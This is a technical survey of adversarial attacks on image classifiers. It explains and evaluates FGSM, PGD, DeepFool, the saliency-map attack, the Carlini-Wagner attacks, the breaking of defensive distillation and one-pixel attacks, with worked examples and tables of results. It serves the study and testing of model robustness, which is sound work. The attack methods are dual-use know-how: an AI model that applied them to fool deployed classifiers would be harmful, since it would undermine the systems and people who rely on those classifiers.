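Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make deep networks almost linear, though not completely so. Gradient descent works best when a network's response is close to a straight line, so popular designs use units that are linear over wide ranges, and engineers tune more curved units to stay in their most linear region. If this near-linearity makes networks vulnerable, an attack derived for linear models should work on them too. The success of such an attack was the main evidence for the explanation.

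They also tested the idea more directly by moving an image of a "4" steadily along the FGSM direction and recording the logits of a network trained on MNIST. The logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. At least along this direction, misclassified images fill a continuous region, which contradicts the "pockets" hypothesis that they appear only at scattered points.

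The same reasoning could explain transfer. If networks trained on similar data all resemble the same linear classifier, a direction that fools one should fool another, often with the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a linear classifier adversarial digits made for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. The gap fits the linear explanation, but 54.3% is also far above chance, since there are nine possible wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not explain all the shared mistakes, and later experiments raised further problems for the linear explanation.

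### Error rates on digits and small photographs

The systematic tests used small images. Most of the MNIST models classified all ten digits, but the logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, only distinguished 3s from 7s. Maxout networks are deep networks in which each unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest.

| Model | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
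|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

FGSM is exact only for logistic regression. The gradient has the same signs as the weights for one digit and the opposite signs for the other, so every "3" gets the same perturbation and every "7" gets its reverse. This pattern raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. To a person, it looks nothing like the difference between the two digits.

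All of these changes are larger than the panda's. An ε of 0.25 on MNIST is a quarter of the range from black to white, about 70 times the size of the panda's change, and it leaves the digits on a visibly grey and mottled background. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.1 is harder to interpret because the researchers had rescaled the images so that pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The change is therefore a fifth of that standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

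The RBF network got more than half the adversarial digits wrong but rarely had high confidence in its wrong answers, as one would expect if linear responses cause confident mistakes. It was also a poor classifier, because a stored pattern does not match a digit that has shifted or changed shape. Deeper versions trained to keep the resistance to attack had high error even on their training images.

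Two other remedies failed. An ensemble that averaged the answers of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member. A generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, mislabelled 97.5% of the attacked images.

### Training on one-step examples

Szegedy and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples in 2013, but L-BFGS was too slow for them to do much of it. FGSM made adversarial training practical. At each training step, Goodfellow and colleagues computed fresh adversarial versions of the current images and then adjusted the weights to lower an average of two losses:

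½ loss(θ, x, y) + ½ loss(θ, x + ε × sign(g), y)

The examples were made anew each time, so they always targeted the current version of the network. Making them adds about one more forward and backward pass per image.

In logistic regression with classes y = 1 and y = −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right. The worst perturbation reduces this margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training on the perturbed images pushes every image's margin to at least that amount. Ordinary weight penalties also discourage large weights, but they continue to do so even when the margin is wide enough. On a maxout network, a penalty of this kind with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left more than 5% of the training digits misclassified, while adversarial training worked well with an ε of 0.25.

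The first benefit was better accuracy on ordinary digits. The maxout network's test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. That average was the best published result for networks that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

Resistance to attack improved far more, with the error on FGSM examples falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of network on images with random noise of the same maximum size added. When the noise moved every pixel by exactly ε up or down, the FGSM error was still 86.2%, and when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε, the error was 90.4%. This failure follows from the √n argument, since random changes mostly cancel and seldom give the network a hard example to learn from.

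An error of 17.9% is about 20 times the network's error on unaltered digits, and its average confidence on those mistakes was 81.4%, so a system that referred doubtful cases to a person would have let most of them through. FGSM examples made for the original, undefended network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made for the new network itself. An attack that uses a network's own gradient should work at least as well as one made for a different network, so this result suggests that a single gradient had become a poor guide to the new network's weak points.

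### Where a single step fails

FGSM computes the slope of the loss once, at the original image, and then moves every pixel value by the full ε. This is the best possible attack on a linear model. If the loss is curved, the slope may change long before the step ends. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction starts at 0.5, climbs to 3 when each value has moved by 4/255, and falls back to 1 at 16/255. With ε set to 16/255, FGSM ends at a loss of 1, although a smaller step in the same direction would have reached 3.

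Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found signs of this on ImageNet. They tested Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet that mislabels about 22% of unaltered photographs. FGSM raised its error rate to only 63% to 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, while repeated small steps towards the label with the lowest predicted probability fooled the network more than 99% of the time. A single step towards that label left accuracy at 27.2% with a budget of 8/255 and 29.5% with 16/255. A perfect attack would never do worse with the larger budget, which allows every change that the smaller one does.

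In a companion study, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), the same three researchers ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The smallest perturbation they tested, 2/255, halved the network's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed about level until 32/255 and fell to almost zero only near 128/255, where people could not recognise the images either.

A network trained on one-step examples can also learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation. This is possible because FGSM uses that label to compute the perturbation, and the result is regular enough for the network to learn the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues named this "label leaking" after finding that a network trained on FGSM images labelled them more accurately than unaltered photographs. They also found the effect in the 2014 MNIST network, but in at most 79 of 10,000 test digits, too few to explain the drop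 to 17.9%. They advised against using FGSM with the correct label to measure robustness, and suggested using the network's predicted label instead.

The most serious weakness of training on one-step adversarial examples was that it gave little protection against attacks that take several steps. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that an Inception v3 network trained this way correctly labelled 77.6% of unaltered images and 73.9% of one-step adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. When the attack took repeated steps towards the least likely label, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. The 17.9% error rate reported in 2014 was also measured with a one-step attack, so the true error within that attack's budget may have been much higher.

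## Taking many small gradient steps within a fixed limit

One remedy for FGSM's failures on curved losses is to take a small step, recalculate the gradient at the new image and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this in 2016 as the basic iterative method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started the same procedure from random points and called it projected gradient descent (PGD), after a standard method for constrained optimisation. PGD has since become the most common white-box attack.

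### The algorithm

The attacker picks a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T. With an L-infinity budget and pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image x (basic iterative method), or from x plus a random change of at most ε to each value (PGD).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Add α to every value whose gradient entry is positive, and subtract α from every value whose entry is negative.
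4. Project the result onto the budget by moving any value that is now more than ε from its original back to exactly ε away.
5. Clip values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
6. Repeat from the second instruction until T steps are complete.

In one line, with gₜ for the gradient at the current image xₜ and "clip" for both corrections:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(gₜ))

With a budget of 8/255, a pixel stored as 250 can end up anywhere from 242 to 255, so a step to 256 becomes 255. FGSM is the same algorithm with one step of size ε from the original image. For an L2 budget, the attack follows the gradient instead of its signs, and projection shrinks any longer perturbation to length ε. The name includes "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on PDF detectors already alternated between a gradient step and a move back within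 the budget.

### A worked example with two pixels

Take a classifier with two labels and an image with two values. Let a and b be the changes to these values, in units of 1/255, with a budget of 4. Suppose the wrong label's logit minus the correct label's is:

s = a + 3b − b² − 5.5

The classifier gives the wrong label when s is above 0. The loss rises whenever s does, so their slopes have the same signs. The slope of s with respect to a is always 1. Its slope with respect to b is 3 − 2b, which is positive when b is below 1.5 and negative when b is above it.

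At the original image both slopes are positive, so FGSM jumps to a = 4, b = 4. There s is 4 + 12 − 16 − 5.5 = −5.5, exactly where it started. Steps of size 1 do better:

| Step | a | b | Slope for b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 3 | −5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 (projected from 5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

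The attack succeeds at the fourth step. After that, b alternates between 1 and 2 and never reaches the best value, 1.5. If the classifier were slightly harder to fool, with 6.1 in place of 5.5, the attack would alternate between two images with s = −0.1 and fail. Steps of 0.5 would succeed, because they would reach a = 4, b = 1.5, where s = 0.15.

### Settings that make a weak model look strong

The steps must add up to at least the budget. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1/255 per step and took 10 steps for a budget of 8/255 and 20 for 16/255, a few more than needed to reach the edge. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD was weaker than FGSM on two sets of tabular security data when it took ten steps of 0.01. It attributes this to projection keeping PGD from reaching the edge of small budgets such as 0.033. But ten steps of 0.01 can cover 0.1, which is well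 over that budget and only a third of the largest one, 0.3. It seems more likely that PGD was weaker because its steps could not reach the edge of the larger budgets.

According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255 generally need up to 100 or 1,000 steps to converge. They recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) showed how using too few steps can overstate a defence's robustness. It examined a defence that trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. The defence's inventors had reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a targeted attack with a budget of 16/255. Raising the number of steps from the default 20 to 100 cut accuracy sharply,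 and with up to 1,000 steps it was 0.6%. The inventors replied that their figure came from other, unreleased networks.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, varied several settings at once on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3. Two of their networks used defences that need little computation and were proposed by the same researchers: logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, and clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of unaltered images. A restart runs the attack again from a new random point, and the attack counts as successful on an image if any run fools the network.

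| Network | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of about 0.2 | The same with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Training on PGD examples | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first attack used the usual settings for MNIST and gave logit squeezing an apparent robust accuracy of 70.6%. Plots of the loss around an image showed many separate peaks for the two low-compute defences, so small steps got stuck on low ones. Larger steps and new starting points can fix that, but more steps can't. Restarts may matter more than steps even for a network that does resist attack. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that 100 steps lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while adding 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%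 on a sample of 1,000 images.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed Auto-PGD because no fixed step size suits every network. The attack starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when the loss stops rising often enough, and then resumes from the best image so far. Across 43 defended networks, average accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD, only slightly lower than the 54.84% under the best fixed-step version. Cinà and colleagues found that many attack implementations return the last image of the run, so they can discard a better one found earlier.

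The choice of loss can matter far more than any of this. Multiplying the logits 5, 3 and 1 by 100 leaves the label "cat" unchanged, but it brings the probability of "cat" so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein replaced this loss with a ratio of logit differences. For a correctly classified image, the ratio is minus the gap between the top two logits, divided by the gap between the first and third. It is −2/4 = −0.5 for the logits 5, 3 and 1, and still −200/400 = −0.5 after they are multiplied by 100. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% against a targeted version with the new loss.

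### One hundred thousand random starts

A network's loss has many peaks within the budget, so gradient steps could stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD examples. For each of five images per dataset, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no outliers.

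The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points within the limit and in directions roughly at right angles to each other. On the straight line between two of these end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the loss had many separate peaks of about the same height.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, which uses only gradients of the loss, would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD finds. A network that withstands PGD would then withstand every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where security is guaranteed only against attackers with limited computing power. As further evidence, they attacked their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network using a different loss, taken from Carlini and Wagner. The network's accuracy was 46.8% under this attack, compared with 45.8%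 under PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Random starts can only find peaks that gradient steps reach from a reasonable share of starting points. If gradient steps from 0.003% of the allowed region led to a much higher peak, 100,000 starts would have about a 95% chance of finding it, but they would probably miss a peak reachable only from a much smaller region.

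Whether the losses fall in a narrow range also depends on the network. Mosbach and colleagues ran 10,000 restarts per image on their MNIST network with clean logit pairing and plotted the final losses. For some images, only a few starts pushed the loss above 2.3, where the correct label's probability falls below 10% and one of the other nine labels must be more likely. The CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell from 89.48% to 0.00% is a harder case for the conjecture, because both attacks used only gradients. Repeating PGD from new starting points can't reveal that its loss function is a poor guide. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns for a similar reason that the basic iterative method, PGD and their variant with momentum are too alike to serve as independent tests.

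A network that resists gradient attacks can be more vulnerable to an attack that uses no gradients. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack, a gradient-free random search, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack left it at 89.75%. Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on eight of nine MNIST networks and tied on the ninth. Mądry and colleagues had expected a network that resists PGD to be even safer against an attacker who can only query it.

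For networks trained on PGD examples, the conjecture has nevertheless held up fairly well. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network only from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Relying on PGD to test a new kind of defence is much riskier, because nobody has checked the shape of its loss.

### Why training on one-step examples fails

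Kurakin and colleagues attacked two versions of the Inception v3 network, one they had trained on one-step adversarial examples and an ordinary one. The attacks took repeated steps either toward the least likely label or away from the correct one. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs at four limits on the size of the perturbation.

| Attack | Network's training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
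|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely label | One-step examples | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Repeated, least likely label | One-step examples | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Repeated, least likely label | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Repeated, away from correct label | One-step examples | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Repeated, away from correct label | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

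The specially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against repeated steps away from the correct label, at every limit. The figures of 23% to 26% at 16/255 also overstate how well both networks resist untargeted attacks. Within the same limit, steps towards the least likely label found mislabelled versions of nearly all the photographs, and any wrong label counts as a success for an untargeted attack.

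*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that the training had mostly made the gradient at the original image less informative, and that taking a small random step before calculating the gradient made the one-step attack stronger again. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that, early in training on CIFAR-10, FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD did. Later, the loss became sharply curved close to the training images, so FGSM missed the harmful direction and raised the loss much less than PGD. This gap did not appear in a network trained on PGD examples.

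Label leaking is a related symptom. Kurakin and colleagues attributed it to the regularity of FGSM's changes. By their strict definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the correct label but misclassifies one made without it. The effect vanished in their tests when the attack took repeated steps, which produce more varied results, or did not use the correct label.

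*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes their explanation because the effect also appeared when the attack did not use the correct label. It suggests that after one-step training, the slopes of the loss at the original and altered images become unrelated or slightly opposed, so the step can lower the loss. This account fits the evidence of curvature and does not depend on hidden information about the label, though both mechanisms could operate at once.

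### What the attack's path reveals

Recent studies have looked at the whole series of images that a PGD run produces. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps against 12 defended networks. Successful attacks took a median of three steps on 11 of the networks and two steps on the other. Failed attacks often cycled between the same few images at the edge of the budget, as in the two-pixel example. On eight networks, failed runs began to repeat after fewer than 100 steps on average, though on two CIFAR-100 networks they rarely repeated.

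If the step size is fixed and there is no randomness, an attack run that returns to an earlier image must repeat the same steps forever. Doldo and colleagues stopped each run at the first repeat, which gave exactly the same robust accuracy with up to 96% fewer steps. A run that starts repeating before it succeeds will never succeed, but one with a different step size or starting point still might.

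They also report that fixed-step PGD often beats Auto-PGD. In their tests, it reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 62.02%, compared with 69.35% for Auto-PGD. That comparison is doubtful, because Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% with Auto-PGD on the same network, with the same budget and loss.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the path of an attack can show how robust a network is. Durgule trained two copies of a small network on PGD examples of clothing images, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Under attack at 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Yet their average loss curves, recorded under attack at 0.1, were nearly the same, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness and that the number of steps before the first wrong label is a better one. But the networks' accuracies at 0.1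 were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar curves. The result does show that a path recorded at one budget reveals little about robustness at a larger one.

Researchers can also use the path to study the loss itself. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) did this with PGD on networks whose input images contain added dimensions. The loss was flat at the training images but rose sharply as soon as the attack moved along those dimensions.

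## Finding the smallest change that fools the model

Minimum-norm attacks search for the misclassified image nearest to the original, while PGD keeps its changes within a preset limit. The L-BFGS search of 2013 was a minimum-norm attack on deep networks, but it was slow. From 2015, researchers developed faster and more accurate ones, including some that change as few pixels as possible.

### DeepFool

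Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a case with an exact answer. A linear classifier with two labels computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and picks the label by the sign of the score. Its boundary, where the score is zero, is flat, so the shortest way to reach it is to go straight at it:

δ = −f(x) × w / ‖w‖₂²

The length of this change is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Suppose an image has two values, and a classifier with weights of 3 and 4 gives it a score of 10. The squared length of the weights is 9 + 16 = 25, so the smallest change is −10/25 × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. It lowers the score by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, to zero. Under the L-infinity norm, the smallest change instead lowers both values by 10/7, about 1.43. If an attacker can change only one value, the smallest change that works is to lower the second by 2.5.

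The score of a deep network is nonlinear, so DeepFool makes a linear approximation of it around the current image, moves to where that approximation reaches zero, and repeats the calculation there. Suppose an image has a single value x, which starts at 4, and the score is x² − 4, so the boundary is at 2. The score starts at 12 with a slope of 8, so the first step is 12/8 = 1.5 and lands at 2.5. The next two steps land at 2.05 and about 2.001. This is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. The steps tend to end on the boundary itself, so DeepFool enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

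With more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to each label's boundary and moves toward the closest one. It divides the gap between the current label's logit and the other label's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 2 higher than the logit for "dog" and 4 higher than the logit for "truck", and the gradient differences have lengths 4 and 10. The distances are then 0.5 and 0.4, so DeepFool moves toward "truck", although "dog" has the higher logit.

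The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbation as a share of the image's L2 size, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network and images | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% (0.11 s) | 25% (over 4 s) | 100% (0.02 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% (1.1 s) | 2.4% (over 50 s) | 12% (0.18 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% (0.8 s) | not reported | 4.7% (0.08 s) |

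DeepFool's main advantage over L-BFGS was speed. The comparison with FGSM favors DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for the L-infinity norm and the researchers gave it a single ε per network, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, while DeepFool fitted its perturbation to each image. When they measured by L-infinity on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a version of DeepFool for that norm, FGSM's perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

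Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained networks on DeepFool examples for five more passes through the data. The average distance to a wrong label rose by 50% on MNIST and by about 40% for the Network in Network. Training on FGSM examples sometimes reduced the distance, and it raised that network's error on ordinary images from 11.5% to 21.2%, perhaps because the perturbations were too large. The researchers measured these distances with DeepFool, which is not guaranteed to find the nearest misclassified image, so part of the gain may mean only that the search had become harder.

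### The saliency map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, aimed to change as few pixels as possible, by any amount. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) computes how raising each pixel would change the output for every label. For a given pixel, let a be the slope of the target label's output and b the sum of the slopes for all other labels. A useful pixel has a positive a and a negative b, and the saliency map scores it as follows:

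score = a × |b| if a > 0 and b < 0, and 0 otherwise

Few pixels meet both conditions alone, so the attack looks for pairs. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with a = 5 and b = 0.1 and another with a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but their values add up to a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, for a score of about 27. The attack turns the best pair fully white, recomputes the slopes and repeats. It stops when the network gives the target label or after changing 112 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels.

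Papernot and colleagues tried to make the model misread each of 30,000 digits as each of the nine others. They succeeded in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts and whitened 32 pixels on average. A version that blackened pixels instead succeeded only 64.7% of the time. The white specks are easy to see, but people can usually still read the digit. In an online test, participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of altered ones with no more than 112 changed pixels.

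Each attack on a digit took less than a second, but Yuan and colleagues call the method very slow. It is slow on larger images because it compares every pair of pixel values at each step. A digit has about 307,000 pairs, while a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values and therefore some 36 billion pairs. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on ImageNet, and its success rate dropped sharply when they searched single pixels instead.

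### The Carlini–Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner developed three targeted attacks in 2016, one for each norm. The L2 attack solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(highest logit of any other label − logit of t, −κ)

With κ set to 0, f is the amount by which the target label t's logit falls below the highest logit, and it is 0 once t has the highest. The L-BFGS attack used the cross-entropy loss instead. Suppose an attack aimed at "dog" has produced logits of 4.0 for cat, 4.1 for dog and 1 for truck. The image already fools the network, but the cross-entropy loss for "dog" is still 0.67, so an attack using that loss would keep pushing the image further. The logit margin f is already 0, so an attack using it only has to shrink the perturbation, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains.

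Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions in place of f on MNIST, and the worst needed perturbations about three times as large as the best. One of the poor ones used the probability of t. Near the original image, this probability is so close to zero and its slope so slight that c had to average about a million before the attack changed the image at all. A short distance away the slope is steep, and with c that large, the attack moves quickly towards t regardless of the size of the change.

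Cutting pixel values off at 0 and 1, as PGD does, interferes with optimisers that carry over momentum from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced each pixel value with a function of a new variable w:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. The attack can then change w freely with Adam, an optimiser that many researchers use for training.

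Because c multiplies f, the smallest c that works usually gives the smallest perturbation. In their tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. They found c by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. When they compared the seven functions, they did this for 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each. They then rounded the pixels to the 256 levels of an image file and, if the rounding spoiled the attack, repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time.

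The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each success, it multiplies each pixel's change by the slope of f to estimate how much that change contributed, then fixes the pixel that contributed least at its original value. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer fool the network by changing the remaining pixels. JSMA instead starts with an empty set of pixels and adds to it.

For L-infinity, adding the norm directly to the problem fails because it penalises only the largest change. If two values have moved by 0.50 and 0.49, the attack reduces the first while the second grows, then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change by the amount it exceeded a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and runs again.

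The table shows the average size of successful perturbations. The L2 rows report results for the easiest wrong label, because DeepFool is untargeted, and the other rows report results for randomly chosen labels.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA, using logits | 56 | 58 | could not run |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
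| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L-infinity | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Basic iterative method | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 |

The new attacks succeeded on every image, and the L0 and L2 versions clearly beat earlier attacks. For L-infinity the advantage was small. The basic iterative method even did better for the easiest wrong label on CIFAR-10, needing a change of 0.0078 compared with 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks as "never worse" than earlier ones. They also write that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of about 0.004. Their averages support this only for untargeted attacks; randomly chosen labels took 0.006 and the least likely labels 0.01.

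Finding a smaller perturbation can also change the conclusion drawn from an experiment. Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on an all-black image and could clearly recognise the target digit for 0, 2, 3 and 5, which they took as a sign that the saliency map finds relevant features. When Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their L0 attack, none of the digits was recognisable. The digit shapes evidently came from pixel changes that weren't needed to fool the network.

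### How they broke defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner wanted strong attacks in order to test a promising defence. Distillation was originally a way of training a small network to copy a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a second network of the same size. Their method divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

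pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

T = 1 is the ordinary softmax. At T = 100 the logits 5, 3 and 1 give nearly equal probabilities of about 34%, 33% and 33%. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image.
3. Train a second network at the same temperature, with these probabilities as the labels.
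4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The probabilities, which show for instance that a badly written 7 resembles a 1, were meant to teach the second network a smoother function. At T = 100, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little loss of accuracy. The slopes that the attack relies on had almost disappeared. For 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

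That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the slopes were so small. A network that trains with its logits divided by a temperature of 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. On MNIST, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits stay this large, so the computed slopes round to zero. This stops JSMA, just as very large logits stop PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

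Dividing all the logits by 100 restores the slopes without changing any label. Carlini and Wagner did this and made two small changes to how JSMA picks pixels. Their attack reached the target label on 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels.

The version of JSMA that uses logits directly also failed, but for a different reason. It treats all changes in the logits as equally important, so it rejects a pixel that adds 10 to the target label's logit if the pixel also adds 15 to the logit of a label the model would not choose anyway. Distillation makes the logits larger and worsens these mistakes. FGSM still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

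Their three new attacks fooled the distilled networks on every image. On MNIST, the distillation temperature had no visible effect on the average L2 distance to a wrong label. They concluded that distillation added almost no protection. That is a fair judgment about security, but it slightly overstates the measured results. For random targets, the average L2 change needed rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Even 0.60 is only about a third of the L2 distance produced by changing every value by 8/255.

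They also broke the defence in a second way, without using the distilled network's slopes. The attack continues until t leads by κ points, so a higher κ requires a larger lead. Images made with κ = 40 to fool an ordinary network nearly always fooled a distilled one too. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant.

### One pixel

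Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) took the L0 attacks to their limit in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* by changing a single pixel to any colour they chose. They searched with differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses by trial and error. It needs no gradients, so the attacker only has to see the network's probabilities.

Each guess is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random guesses. In every round it makes 400 new ones, each from three existing guesses a, b and c picked at random:

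new guess = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

If the three old guesses have horizontal positions of 10, 20 and 14, the new one is at 13. The search compares each new guess with one old guess and keeps the one that does more to raise the probability of the target label, or to lower that of the correct label. It runs for at most 100 rounds.

On CIFAR-10 images that the networks had labelled correctly, the untargeted attack fooled three networks 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2% of the time. Targeted attacks succeeded in only 4% to 6% of attempts. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, about 68%, from a version of the dataset that contains rotated, blurred and otherwise altered images. For that test, Su and colleagues also included pictures that the networks had misclassified, which probably lie close to a boundary. Random one-pixel changes alone fooled one of the networks on 49.7% of the images in that test.

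CIFAR-10 images have only 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet, Su and colleagues tested 150 photographs, shrunk to 227 by 227 pixels, on a version of AlexNet that was right 57% of the time. The attack worked on 16% of the photographs, and the wrong label the model chose had an average probability of only 23%.

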